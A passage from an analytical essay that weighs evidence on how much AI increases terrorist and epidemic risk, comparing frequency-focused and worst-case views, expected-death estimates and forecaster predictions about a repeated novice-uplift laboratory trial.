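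Neither paper dismisses the worst cases. CSIS calls for regular reappraisal as AI improves, and Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases more severe but makes the more likely cases only moderately worse. They also say armed groups adopt a technology through clumsy experiments, then refinement, then a sharp rise in effective use. If that is right, a group's clumsy use of AI in 2025 is a reason to expect a delay, but it is weak evidence of what the group will do in 2028 and doesn't show that the eventual harm will be limited.

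The opposing view is that waiting for incidents means waiting for the harm. Carpenter and colleagues argue that we can't learn the probability of a certain kind of disaster from a history that doesn't include one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a practical version of this argument. The length of task that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so it grows about eightfold in the year an insurer might spend collecting data on losses. The paper recommends using test results to set prices instead. CSIS's own history also includes a supporting example, the attacks of 11 September 2001, which combined hijacking and suicide attacks in a way nobody had done before.

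Much of the disagreement is about whether to focus on how often attacks happen or on how much harm to expect. Tech Against Terrorism has linked AI to a little over 70 deaths in more than 30 cases. If AI raised the yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by 0.4 percentage points, it would add 400 expected deaths a year. CSIS could be right about nearly every attack that happens, and the epidemic could still account for most of the expected harm. But forecasters' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. If the true increase is a hundred times smaller, it adds only 4 expected deaths a year, and the ordinary attacks matter more.

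Each side's argument implies some evidence that should change its mind. CSIS, Broekaert and Clarke rely on the difficulty of practical work and on terrorists' caution, so they should worry more if a new laboratory trial found that current models helped novices succeed, or if investigators found groups using AI to attempt attacks that had previously been beyond them. A foiled attempt should be enough, because it would show that a group had used AI this way even if nobody died.

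People who worry about the worst cases should become less worried if skilled testers repeatedly fail to get current models to help with an essential step, or if good trials keep finding no uplift. They should also become less worried, though more slowly, if capable models are freely downloadable for years and police and company records show hardly anyone trying to misuse them for mass killing. If they dismiss every trial that found no uplift because a newer model has come out, their worry becomes impossible to test.

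The panel in the second survey said in advance how a repeat of the laboratory trial would change its risk estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, the median estimate would be 1.3%. The panel's median prediction for a repeat in 2026 was that only 7% of novices would succeed with AI.
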